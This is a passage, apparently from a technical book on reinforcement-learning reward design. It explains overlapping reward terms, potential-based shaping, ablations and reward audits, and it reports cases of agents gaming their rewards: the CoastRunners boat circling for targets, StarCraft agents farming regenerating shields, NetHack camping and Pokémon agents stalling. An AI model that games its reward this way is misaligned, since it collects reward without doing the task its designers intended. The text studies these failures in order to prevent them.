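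But subtracting the average enemy reward also adds to the reward for a kill. The victim receives −1 for dying, which lowers the average enemy reward by 0.2 and so gives each hero on the killer's team 0.2. If the victim started at full health, it has also lost 2 for the damage, which gives each hero on the killer's team another 0.4. The total of 0.6 equals the offset taken from the killer, and the killer's four teammates each gain 0.6 too. (If the victim earns reward for coming back to life at full health, that cancels the 0.4.) The −0.6 therefore makes up for only part of the overlapping reward for a kill, which includes this gain as well as the gold and experience reward.

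Another adjustment, called team spirit, shares rewards among teammates. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ lies between 0 and 1. At τ = 0, the killer of the level-6 victim keeps the whole 1.95. At τ = 1, each of the five heroes gets 0.39. The team's total is the same, so sharing doesn't reduce double counting. It does make a kill less attractive to the killer compared with a win, which pays every hero 5 at any τ. The researchers began with a low τ because a hero learns individual skills faster from a reward that depends on its own actions, and raised it later.

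The last adjustment multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes grow much stronger during a game and collect far more gold and experience towards the end, so without this correction training would concentrate on the late game. The level-6 kill is worth 1.17 if it comes after 10 minutes, and the level-19 kill is worth 1.68 if it comes after 30 minutes, which reduces the ratio between them from 4 to 1.4. The scaling shrinks the overlapping rewards and the offset by the same factor, so it doesn't change the double counting within a kill, but it increases the weight of winning relative to everything else.

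### Did the offset matter?

Nobody reported training OpenAI Five without the negative weights, so it's unclear whether the agent would otherwise have chased kills at the expense of winning. In the shorter runs that Berner and colleagues used for comparisons, the agent looked ahead about 180 seconds, so a win worth 5 that was half an hour away was worth about 0.0002 now. The smaller rewards therefore determined nearly everything the agent did early in the game, and their sizes relative to each other mattered more than comparing them with the reward for winning would suggest.

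*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports one small experiment in which the agent was rewarded only for the result of the game, with its horizon lengthened to an hour so that it could take that result into account. The agent reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written program about 100 and the version that beat the champions 254. It learned far more slowly than an agent with the full reward, so the other terms did speed up learning. But because the experiment removed them all at once, it can't show what any two of them did in combination.

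During the main project, the agent developed a bad habit of gathering all five heroes in one of the three lanes that connect the bases and fighting anyone who came along, which gave up the gold and experience available in the other two. Berner and colleagues describe this as a local minimum, because it earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term. The habit may look like exploitation, since group fighting earns several overlapping rewards, but the agent was failing to maximise its summed reward, and a better learner would have dropped it. The researchers responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalising them 0.15 for every second in the wrong one. A later comparison found that this had made little difference.

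Another incident suggests that the summed reward did not perfectly track winning. While looking for a bug, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55 per cent of its games against the original. Its summed reward was about the same as the original's, and the researchers think this is why training had never produced the improvement.

### The boat that never finished

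OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known exploit in a game, which involves no overlap between reward terms. The agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course, although most people would think the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well the agent raced.

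The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players. According to OpenAI, no boat could score as much by completing the course in the normal way. Better training would therefore not have stopped the circling, which was the better policy for the reward the agent had.

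Some retellings of the CoastRunners example change the reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that was rewarded for collecting items and for winning the race, which could make the example look like a case of two interacting terms. OpenAI describes only a score for targets.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exploit also depended on the course. The agent would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or if there had been no lagoon. A designer could not have predicted the problem from the reward formula alone, because the formula doesn't show that targets come back or that three of them are close together.

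### Shields, monsters and flowers

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour, most of them directly from the researchers involved. They chose the anecdotes for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how common such exploits are. But it includes three more games in which agents collected a shaping reward instead of progressing.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each soldier. The designers rewarded the agents for reducing enemies' hit points or shield points. One of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped create the benchmark, recalls that the agents learned to leave Protoss enemies alive, wait for their shields to recover and then damage them again.

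Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, and the agents earn 1 for each point of damage. Killing the enemy straight away earns 150. Each time the agents let its shield recover fully and deplete it again, they earn another 50, so three recoveries double the reward from one enemy. Each point of damage comes off either hit points or shields, so the two don't overlap. Samvelyan gives no figures for how often the agents did this or how many battles they lost because of it.

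NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is a less clear example of reward exploitation. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface, which agents almost never manage. Researchers therefore often use the game's score as the reward. The score gives points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

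The points for monsters could explain this camping by themselves. The danger of the deeper levels may also have contributed, since a dead agent scores nothing more. The score has several parts, which may overlap, but Dharna and colleagues report no experiment that separated them.

The third case is an early attempt by Peter Whidden to train an agent to play Pokémon Red. His program stored a shrunken copy of each new screen and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen differed enough from all the stored ones. The agent quickly left its starting room, then stayed in a part of the first town with moving water, flowers and people. The animations kept producing screens that counted as new, and these were easier to collect than the ones in the next town. When Whidden raised the threshold for how much a screen had to differ, the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. He changed only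 that threshold, so it's fairly certain that the novelty reward caused the problem.

### Clinging on in a lost battle

Player-against-player Pokémon battles offer a more recent case with several terms. Each side sends out one Pokémon at a time and loses when its whole team has fainted. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) uses this reward:

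R = health + ½ × status + fainting + 100 × win

The health term rewards the agent for the share of health that its active Pokémon gains and its opponent's loses, and penalizes it for the reverse. The status term does the same for conditions such as poisoning. The fainting term adds 1 for each opposing Pokémon knocked out and subtracts 1 for each of the agent's own. The researchers intended the reward for winning to outweigh these terms.

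The health and fainting terms overlap, so taking an opponent from full health to a knockout earns 1 from each. Even with this double counting, six such knockouts earn only 12, compared with 100 for winning.

The researchers nevertheless found what they call qualitative evidence that their agents exploited the smaller reward terms. In clearly lost positions, agents tended to keep themselves alive with recovery moves. The researchers report no numbers for this behaviour.

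Unlike the Bulbasaur agent in Pokémon Red, these agents can't build up reward by healing over and over. An agent that recovers half its health gains 0.5 and loses 0.5 when the opponent takes that health away, so the cycle adds no net reward, apart from the effect of discounting.

The agent can gain by delaying penalties. Suppose its Pokémon has half its health left and is about to faint, which will bring a penalty of 0.5 for lost health and 1 for fainting. If γ = 0.99 and the agent delays fainting for ten turns, the discounted penalty falls from 1.5 to 1.36. This saves 0.14, compared with 0.10 if only the fainting term existed. The overlap between the two terms therefore somewhat increases the incentive to stall.

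The win term could easily matter more. Because its weight is 100, a recovery move that raised the chance of winning by 0.14 percentage points would be worth as much as the whole delay. Such an increase is possible because opponents make mistakes. If the reward also penalizes losing, postponing the loss would gain the agent far more than postponing a faint. Without a version of the agent trained on the win term alone, one can't tell whether the clinging exploited the smaller terms or was a persistent attempt to win.

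### Which exploits came from overlap?

None of the game studies found an exploit that disappeared when researchers removed either of two overlapping reward terms, so none proves that the overlap caused the exploit. The table groups the cases, including the bicycle agent that rode in circles, by the best available explanation.

| Case | Do the terms overlap? | Explanation of the behaviour | Evidence |
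|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Yes, for kills and for the win | No exploit reported | The designers describe the overlap and their offset |
| Pokémon Red, healing at home | Yes, levels and healing | Overlap plausible | Nobody removed the level term from these agents |
| Pokémon battles, clinging on | Yes, health and fainting | Overlap plausible, but weakly supported | Observation only |
| PokeRL, pacing | Probably, several movement terms | Single term | The distance reward alone would pay for pacing |
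| NetHack, camping | Unclear | Probably a single term | Observation only |
| Pokémon Red, Bulbasaur and the bats | Yes, but not during the loop | Single term | The loop stopped when researchers removed the healing term |
| Pokémon Red, watching flowers | No | Single term | It stopped when Whidden raised the threshold |
| CoastRunners | No | Single term | The score for targets was the whole reward |
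| StarCraft II, shields | No | Single term | Samvelyan's account of the reward |
| Bicycle | No | Single term | Progress earned reward and retreat cost nothing |

OpenAI Five is the only case where the designers themselves identified overlap between reward terms, and they had corrected for some of it in advance. Careful designers may prevent the exploits that would otherwise reveal the effects of overlap, or the overlap may have been harmless. Only a training run without the correction could distinguish the two explanations.

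The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that every added shaping term gives the agent something new to exploit. The number of possible interactions between terms grows faster than the number of terms. OpenAI Five's 21 entries form 210 pairs, far too many to test by retraining. In most of the cases in the table, however, a single repeatable reward was enough for the agent to exploit.

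## Potential-based shaping and several potentials at once

Potential-based shaping removes the profit from repeating a rewarded behaviour, whether one term pays for it or several do. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*. An agent that moves from s to s′ then receives the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to the task reward. Here γ must be the discount factor that the agent trains with.

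In the corridor, let the potential be 0.2 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, picking up the key gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. Putting it down on the next step gives −0.2, which is −0.198 when discounted to the time of the pick-up, so the two rewards cancel. An agent that repeats this forever gets a total discounted reward of 0, instead of the 10.05 it got before, so going to the door is again the best policy.

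Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this works in general. A policy is optimal with a potential-based shaping reward exactly when it is optimal without it. They also proved that, without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't be sure that any other kind of added reward won't make a worse policy look best. Some other shaping terms are still safe in particular games. For example, a reward for only the first pick-up of the key isn't a change in the potential of the agent's square and key, but it leaves the direct route best. The designer has to check such a term against the game, which isn't necessary with a potential.

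### How the rewards cancel

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its first three shaping rewards, discounted to the start, are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

When we add them up, γΦ(s₁) in the first line cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way. After N steps, only the two ends remain:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the game goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, γᴺ shrinks towards zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change its starting state, so the shaping reward moves the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays best. The same argument applies from any later state, with that state in place of s₀.

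Klassen points out that the theorem also applies to near-optimal policies. A policy whose return is 0.3 below the optimum with the shaping reward is also 0.3 below the optimum without it. This matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

To see the cancellation in a loop, take the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 from an example of Klassen's and put them on four states, A to D, arranged in a circle. With γ = 0.99, one lap from A pays this:

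| Move | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start of the lap |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 2.97 | 2.97 |
| B to C | 0.99 × 6 − 3 = 2.94 | 2.91 |
| C to D | 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 2.91 | 2.85 |
| D to A | 0.99 × 0 − 9 = −9 | −8.73 |
| Whole lap | | 0 |

After three moves the agent is 8.73 ahead, and the fourth move cancels the entire gain. Stopping at D doesn't help, because each step spent there gives a reward of 0.99 × 9 − 9, or −0.09. If the agent stays forever, these small penalties also add up to 8.73 when discounted to the start.

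The γ in the formula is easy to leave out, but without it the agent can again gain reward by circling. If the designer uses the plain change Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward, the four moves give 3, 3, 3 and −9. These sum to zero, but the gains come before the loss, and discounting reduces the weight of the later loss. Each lap is then worth 0.18, and circling forever is worth 4.5.

### Overlapping potentials add up to one potential

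Now suppose the designer uses several potential-based terms with fixed weights. Their weighted sum is

w₁[γΦ₁(s′) − Φ₁(s)] + w₂[γΦ₂(s′) − Φ₂(s)] + …

and collecting the parts that refer to the same state gives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where

Φ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + …

A sum of potentials is itself a potential, so the theorem covers it. Even if the terms are strongly correlated or exact duplicates, the best policy under the shaped reward is still the best policy for the task reward. In the coin loop, two terms that were each too small to matter alone added up to a reward for never finishing. Potential-based terms can't add up to such a reward, however many of them count the same progress.

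Every shaping term must have this form, because the agent can exploit an ordinary bonus for a repeatable event regardless of the other terms. Weights that change during an episode also need care. Suppose a weight falls from 1 to 0 and the designer multiplies the shaping reward by it. The agent can then gain 0.198 by picking up the key early and lose nothing by putting it down later. The designer should instead multiply the potential by the weight, which makes the potential depend on time. Forbes and colleagues recount earlier work showing that a time-dependent potential still preserves the best policies.

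So double counting among potentials can't mislead an agent that has finished learning, but it can still affect how the agent learns. Two conflicting potentials may also cancel out where the agent needs guidance.

### Acting on the most reliable signal

In *Combining Multiple Correlated Reward and Shaping Signals by Measuring Confidence*, Brys, Nowé and colleagues (2014) try to use several correlated signals without adding them together. They start from a precise version of the idea that a good policy for one objective is good for all.

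For each objective, the designer chooses a tolerance ε, the largest difference that doesn't matter. The objectives are correlated if, among all solutions within ε of the best on at least one objective, no objective varies by more than its own ε. For example, a traffic engineer might not care about differences of less than 2 seconds in average delay. If the shortest possible delay is 38 seconds, delay and throughput (the number of cars that get through) are correlated only if every policy within tolerance of the best throughput keeps the delay to 40 seconds or less. Every policy that keeps the delay to 40 seconds or less must also be within tolerance of the best throughput. An engineer with a tolerance of half a second might say that the same two objectives conflict.

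Few problems come with objectives like these, but a designer can use the theorem to make them by copying the task reward several times and adding a different potential-based term to each copy. All the copies have the same optimal policies, so the designer doesn't have to trade one off against another, but each may be informative in a different part of the game.

The agent learns a separate set of *Q-values* for each copy. A Q-value estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. Before each move, the agent finds the set that separates the available actions most clearly and uses only that set to choose its action.

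To do this, the agent needs more than one number per action. Brys and colleagues used *tile coding*, which lays several offset grids over the state space. Each grid stores a weight for the cell that contains the current state, and the Q-value is the sum of these weights. The agent treats the weights as repeated measurements and applies a paired t-test, which compares the average difference between two actions with how much that difference varies from grid to grid.

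Suppose there are four grids and two actions. For the first signal, the weights for the two actions differ by 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, which gives a t-statistic of 7.3. For the second, they differ by 3, −2, 4 and −1. The average difference is larger, but the differences vary in sign from grid to grid and the statistic is only 0.7, so the agent acts on the first signal. Multiplying all of a signal's weights by ten wouldn't change its statistic, so the designer doesn't have to balance the terms against one another.

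A clear difference can still be wrong, though, because the test will indicate high confidence if all the grids have learned the same mistake. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness, since all the models in an ensemble can make the same error.

### What the experiments found

The first test used a simulated town with four junctions. A separate agent controlled the lights at each one and decided every two seconds whether to change them. Brys and colleagues ran each method 100 times, for 30,000 simulated seconds.

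| Training signal | Average delay at the end (seconds) | Accumulated delay over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput only | 55.3 | 32,617 |
| Delay only | 38.9 | 21,747 |
| Weighted sum, tuned weights | 38.8 | 21,154 |
| Most confident estimate | 38.6 | 20,927 |

Accumulated delay fell by only 4 per cent compared with training on delay alone, and the weighted sum achieved most of that reduction. But in the run examined, the agent acted on its throughput estimate more than 70 per cent of the time, although throughput was by far the worst signal on its own and a designer who had tested each term separately would have discarded it. The agent relied on throughput mainly when the queue at the green light was longer, and more on delay when the queues were balanced or the queue at the red light was longer.

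In the second test, two predators chased one prey on a 20-by-20 grid. The prey moved at random a fifth of the time and otherwise fled. The task reward was 1 for a catch. Three potentials rewarded a predator for being close to the prey, for being on the opposite side of it from the other predator, and for keeping away from the other predator. They overlap but also conflict, since two predators close to the prey can't be far apart.

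Each method had 1,000 runs of 1,000 episodes. The researchers tried the potentials both at their raw size and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. (For the raw potentials, they chose the weights in the sum to make the three terms equally large.)

| Training signal | Steps to catch the prey, scaled | Steps to catch the prey, raw |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 117 | 117 |
| Closeness | 90 | 452 |
| Opposite sides | 110 | 111 |
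| Separation | 102 | 1,257 |
| Weighted sum of all three | 94 | 103 |
| Most confident estimate | 88 | 88 |

These figures are from the end of training. With scaled potentials, the sum did slightly worse than closeness alone, and the researchers could not improve on closeness by tuning the weights. Choosing a signal for each state did slightly better and reduced the total number of training steps by 4 per cent. The agent tended to use closeness when the prey was far away, separation at middle distances, and the angle between the predators near the end of the chase.

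These results are the best argument for having several correlated terms, but they support keeping the terms separate more than adding them up. The method has to learn a set of Q-values for each term, and it was tested on two small problems. PPO agents, like those in Pokémon Red and Dota 2, don't choose actions by comparing Q-values, so their designers would have to adapt the method.

Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues tried voting instead in *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it on mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Each step gives a reward of -1. One potential rewarded being further to the right, where the goal is, another height and a third speed. The program learned a policy from each potential, and one without shaping, from the same random driving. The four policies then voted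 on each action.

Without the speed potential, the vote averaged −211 over 1,000 runs, better than any single policy. The policies for height and position scored −283 and −310, and the unshaped one −336. With the speed potential included, the speed policy alone scored −159 and the vote −169. Voting helped a designer who didn't know which potential was best, though it scored slightly worse than the best policy if one potential was outstanding. Since the driving was random throughout, the potentials can't have helped by guiding exploration. The researchers think the potentials helped information about the goal spread faster through the estimates.

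### The same optimum at a different speed

With raw separation as its potential, a predator still needed 1,257 steps after a thousand episodes, compared with 117 without shaping. Shaping left the best policy unchanged, as the theorem guarantees, but the shaped agent was much further from finding it.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how this can happen by comparing two Q-learning agents. Each agent keeps a table of Q-values. After each step, it moves the entry for the action it took part of the way towards the reward plus γ times the best entry for the next state. One agent receives potential-based shaping rewards and starts with zeros in its table. The other receives no shaping rewards but starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s.

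Given the same experience, the two agents change their tables by the same amount at every step. Their entries for a state always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action, so both agents prefer the same actions. A potential is therefore equivalent to an initial guess about how good each state is. Five copies of the same potential are equivalent to a guess five times as high, which the agent has to unlearn if it is wrong.

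Even with a perfect potential, learning can be slow if the initial Q-values don't suit it. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the best achievable return from each square of a 25 by 25 grid as the potential. Each step along the best route then gives a total reward of exactly 0, and any other step gives less. An agent whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, but agents whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps.

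The reason is in the first update. If all the Q-values start at Q₀, the first reward R for an action moves its estimate towards R + γQ₀. The estimate rises only if

R > (1 − γ)Q₀

With γ = 0.99 and Q₀ = 1, the reward has to exceed 0.01 to raise an action's estimated value. A step towards the goal with a reward of 0.005 lowers the estimate, so the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried.

This limits how large a potential can usefully be, and overlapping terms can add up to more than the limit. Suppose that the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and that the Q-values start at 0. If the potential one step before the goal is 0.4, the shaped reward for the last step is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the designer includes three copies, the potential there is 1.2 and the reward for the last step is −0.2. The first time the agent reaches the goal, the update therefore lowers the Q-value of the move that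 got it there. The agent will correct this eventually, but success is rare early in training, so correction can take a long time. In the pursuit game, the raw distances ran to dozens of squares while the reward for a catch was 1, which may be why the distances did so much harm.

Terms that measure different things can also interfere. With γ = 0.99, a step that raises one potential from 1 to 1.05 gives a shaping reward of about 0.04. If a second potential stays constant at 9, the same step gives 0.99 × 10.05 − 10, or about −0.05. The step is still better than standing still, which would give −0.10, but it now looks worse than an untried action with an initial estimate of 0.

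To fix this, Müller and Kudenko shift the potential of every non-final state by a constant, which adds a fixed amount b to the reward for each ordinary step. The right b is (1 − γ)Q₀ minus the usual task reward per step, where Q₀ is the agent's initial Q-value. On the grid, when only the goal gave a reward, agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if b matched their initial Q-values. The idea also worked with a neural network on mountain car, where a shift of 1, which cancels the reward of −1 per step, gave the best policies in ten training runs. However, a neural network's estimates for unvisited states drift during training, so the designer can't match them exactly.

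### The last state of an episode

The cancellation leaves one term, γᴺΦ(s_N), which vanishes only if the game never ends. Most games end, and the agent can influence the final state s_N.

Suppose an agent can finish after ten moves in one of two places. The goal gives a reward of 1 and has a potential of 0. A dead end gives no reward and has a potential of 2. With γ = 0.99, the goal is worth 0.91 at the start and the dead end is worth 0.99¹⁰ × 2, or 1.81, so the shaping reward has changed the best policy from reaching the goal to reaching the dead end.

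The fix is to set the potential of the final state to zero, whatever it would otherwise be. The shaping reward for the last step is then −Φ of the state the agent leaves, so no term from the final state's potential remains. Müller and Kudenko stress that this also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short.

The repair had a side effect in some of their own runs. When each step gave a reward of −1, the shift made the potentials strongly negative, so resetting them to zero at the time limit gave a large bonus. Some agents then kept moving in and out of a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. In theory they would eventually have found the goal, but they did not during training.

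The theorem holds in a weaker form for games with several learning agents. Potential-based shaping preserves the *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A game can have more than one equilibrium, and shaping may influence which one the agents reach.

### Rewards that depend on history

A reward for visiting a square for the first time depends on where the agent has been, so a potential based on its current position can't express it. One solution is to add the record of visited squares to the state. The potential could then be 0.005 times the number of squares visited so far, modeled on the navigation term in Pokémon Red.

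This would preserve the best policy but give the agent rather different feedback as it learns. With that study's discount factor of 0.997, the reward for discovering a new square after n squares is 0.005 × [0.997(n + 1) − n], which is negative from about 333 squares on. Discovering a new square is always better than revisiting an old one, but from that point the agent would receive a small penalty for either.

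Many exploration bonuses can't be written as functions of the state, because they come from a neural network that changes as the agent trains. Forbes and colleagues developed a method that works for any bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's future actions. The agent receives the bonus as usual, and their method subtracts the discounted total at the last step of the episode.

Suppose an episode lasts four steps and the bonuses on the first three are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. With γ = 0.99, their discounted sum is 1.82. The bonus on the last step is discounted by 0.99³, so it has to be −1.82 / 0.99³, or −1.88, to cancel that sum.

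Dividing by a power of γ has little effect in a short game but is unworkable in a long one. In a Pokémon Red episode of 10,240 steps with γ = 0.997, cancelling a bonus of 0.005 from the first step would require subtracting more than 100 billion at the last. Forbes and colleagues also offer a version that avoids this problem by cancelling each bonus after a fixed number of steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner.

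They tested both on a small maze in which the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The task reward was 1 for success. The agent also received a bonus of 0.025/n for its nth visit to each position, counted separately with and without the key. With γ = 0.995, an agent about to reach the goal could gain by waiting a step if it had visited its current position fewer than four times. Some versions subtracted the average bonus so that the reward from ordinary steps averaged about zero. The table shows the results over 10 million training steps.

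| Exploration bonus | Training steps needed | Episode length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Taken back at the end | Did not converge | 634.7 |
| Taken back at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Taken back after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Taken back after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| Taken back after 1 step, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

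With the ordinary bonus, the agent learned to reach the goal but also to dawdle on the way. With most of the repaired bonuses, it learned faster and dawdled less or hardly at all. The version that failed applies its entire penalty at the last step, which Forbes and colleagues think can lead an agent to treat places near the end of the maze as bad.

All the repaired versions have the same guarantee, yet one failed completely and another ended with episodes about 43 per cent longer than the best. The delay is also a strange thing to rely on, because every bonus is taken back and an agent that had learned perfectly would ignore them all. The bonuses help only until the agent learns this. Forbes and colleagues make the same point, and warn that in an easier game the agent may learn to ignore the bonus before it has solved the task.

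### A bad task reward stays bad

Potential-based shaping preserves whatever policy is best under the task reward, even one the designer doesn't want. In CoastRunners, the task reward was the score for hitting targets. A potential that rose with progress around the course might have delayed the agent in finding the lagoon, but circling there would have remained the better policy. Müller and Kudenko point out that the incentive to end at the goal must come from the original reward, because potential-based shaping can't create it.

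The designer therefore has to decide which terms are hints and which are aims. Progress towards a goal, or holding a key, is a hint and can safely become a potential. But if the designer wants the agent to avoid damage even when damage would help it win sooner, a potential for health won't work, because the agent eventually loses any reward the potential gives it for staying healthy. That preference has to go into the task reward, where it can overlap with other terms and the theorem offers no protection.

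## Removing, capping and gating reward terms

When a designer can't turn overlapping terms into potentials, they can remove one of them, cap the reward it gives, or gate it so that it gives reward only when the agent succeeds. Any of these changes can also remove something useful, so it helps to identify the overlapping terms first.

### Logging each term

If the training software records only the summed reward, nobody can see which terms the reward came from. A more useful log has one line per episode, listing the amount from each term and a measure of task success that is not part of the reward.

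Such a log can show overlap that isn't apparent from a correlation. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, and one term rewards each program that runs while another rewards each program that passes its tests.

| | Passed the tests | Failed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ran | 400 | 540 |
| Crashed | 0 | 60 |

None of the 60 crashed programs passed, though about 24 would have if the two results were independent. This suggests that the agent can't earn the second term without the first, even though the correlation between the terms is only 0.21. The designer should confirm this in the reward code, since this particular policy may just never have tried the combination.

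Correlation also does not reflect the terms' weights. To see how much a term influences training, the designer can divide the covariance between the weighted term and the summed reward by the variance of the summed reward. The shares of all the terms add up to 1. If a task term and a shaping term each have variance 1 and weight 1, with a correlation of 0.5, each has a share of one half. If the designer then adds a duplicate of the shaping term, the total share of shaping rises to 71 per cent and that of the task term falls to 29 per cent.

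*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a log of this kind for a search agent, a language model that answers questions by looking things up. Each line records the reward components, the correctness of the answer, the searches, the documents they returned and the type of failure. The agent mostly found the right evidence but gave an imprecise answer on one set of questions, and mostly failed to find the evidence on another. Accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two problems.

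Because correlations change with the policy, the designer has to recalculate them during training. The correlation between each term and task success is the most useful to track. If the reward from a term keeps rising while this correlation falls, the agent may have learned to collect that reward without completing the task.

### Removing terms singly and in pairs

A log shows which terms pay together, but only retraining shows what the agent does without them. Since either of two terms may be enough to sustain an exploit, the designer has to remove them together as well as singly and compare four success rates:

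interaction = (both terms) − (without A) − (without B) + (without either)

The table illustrates the result with the coin loop. A 1 means that the best policy finishes the game, and a 0 means that it loops forever. The discount factor is 0.99, as before.

| Pay per lap (coin term + score term) | Both terms | Without coin | Without score | Without either | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
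| 0.3 + 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 + 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The interaction is −1 when the loop needs both terms, 0 when the coin term alone causes it, and +1 when either term is enough.

Success rates are noisy, and the interaction combines four of them. If each version has n training runs whose results have standard deviation σ, the interaction has a standard error of 2σ/√n, compared with √2·σ/√n for the effect of removing one term. Measuring the interaction with the same precision therefore takes twice as many runs of each version.

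The number of versions also grows quickly. A reward with K terms needs one version with every term, K with one term removed and K(K − 1)/2 with two removed. Four terms make 11 versions. With five seeds each and 36 hours per run, as in the Pokémon Red study by Pleines and colleagues, that comes to 1,980 hours. A reward with 21 entries, like OpenAI Five's, would need 232 versions. Most designers will have to use the log to choose a few suspicious pairs to test.

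Testing even single removals can exceed a small budget. Verma planned to remove three of the search agent's secondary terms one by one. The first experiment ran out of memory after about 618 steps, Verma paused the second after about 250, and the third had not started when the book came out.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

Designers can spot some faults in the reward formula before any training. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) proposed eight checks for these and applied them to published research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details.

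| What the check looks for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Shaping that may change the best policy | 13 of 19 publications clearly used shaping terms |
| Preferences that people would reject | 7 of 9 rewards preferred crashing halfway to staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Loopholes that an agent can learn | No catastrophic ones, but one car clung to the centre of the track |
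| Missing outcomes | All 10 rewards lacked at least one |
| Redundant terms | No count given |
| Design by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process |
| An incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 publications |

(One of the rewards came from a racing video game, to which real safety standards hardly apply.)

For the risk check, the researchers calculated how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would earn more reward than driving it. Even under the most cautious reward function, a driver could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds and still earn more reward than by leaving the car parked.

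A reward that fails any of the first five checks has a fault. Knox and colleagues treat the last three, including redundancy, as warnings. This seems right for redundancy, since overlapping terms can add up to a sensible total. They worry that overlap can put too much weight on one part of what the designer wants and make the combined effect hard to understand.

One example is a reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs. Suppose a typical crash does 50 units of harm to people, 20 to other property and 30 to the car. The collision penalty covers all 100 units, and the repair penalty adds another 30, so the reward counts the damage to the car twice. If the designer deletes the repair penalty, the agent no longer has a reason to avoid wearing out the brakes. Deleting the collision penalty instead would mean that an agent that runs someone over is penalized only for the repairs to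 the car.

Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the terms instead. A collision penalty of 70 would cover people and other property, and the repair penalty would cover the car, for a correct total of 100. They acknowledge that this is not always easy. A team that deletes a whole term to pass the redundancy check can easily fail the check for missing outcomes.

Knox and colleagues did not count redundant reward terms, so how common they are remains unknown. Their survey is better evidence that designers seldom examine their rewards. None of the eight closely studied publications with clear shaping terms identified which parts of the reward were shaping and which were the task.

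### What experts do by trial and error

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how people design rewards. They gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

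Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Simply giving a reward of 1 for each step without hunger would have worked with any of the available algorithms. But 97 per cent of participants added shaping, and on average they tried 4.1 different rewards.

When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the final rewards had a best policy that did as well on the real task as the best possible one, but only 47 per cent did when food and water were in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave the agent 1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 when it was hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under this reward was to stand at the water and drink forever, since the agent could keep collecting 0.3 without eating. The agent must quench its thirst before it can eat, so rewarding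 it for not being thirsty is like rewarding the corridor agent for its key.

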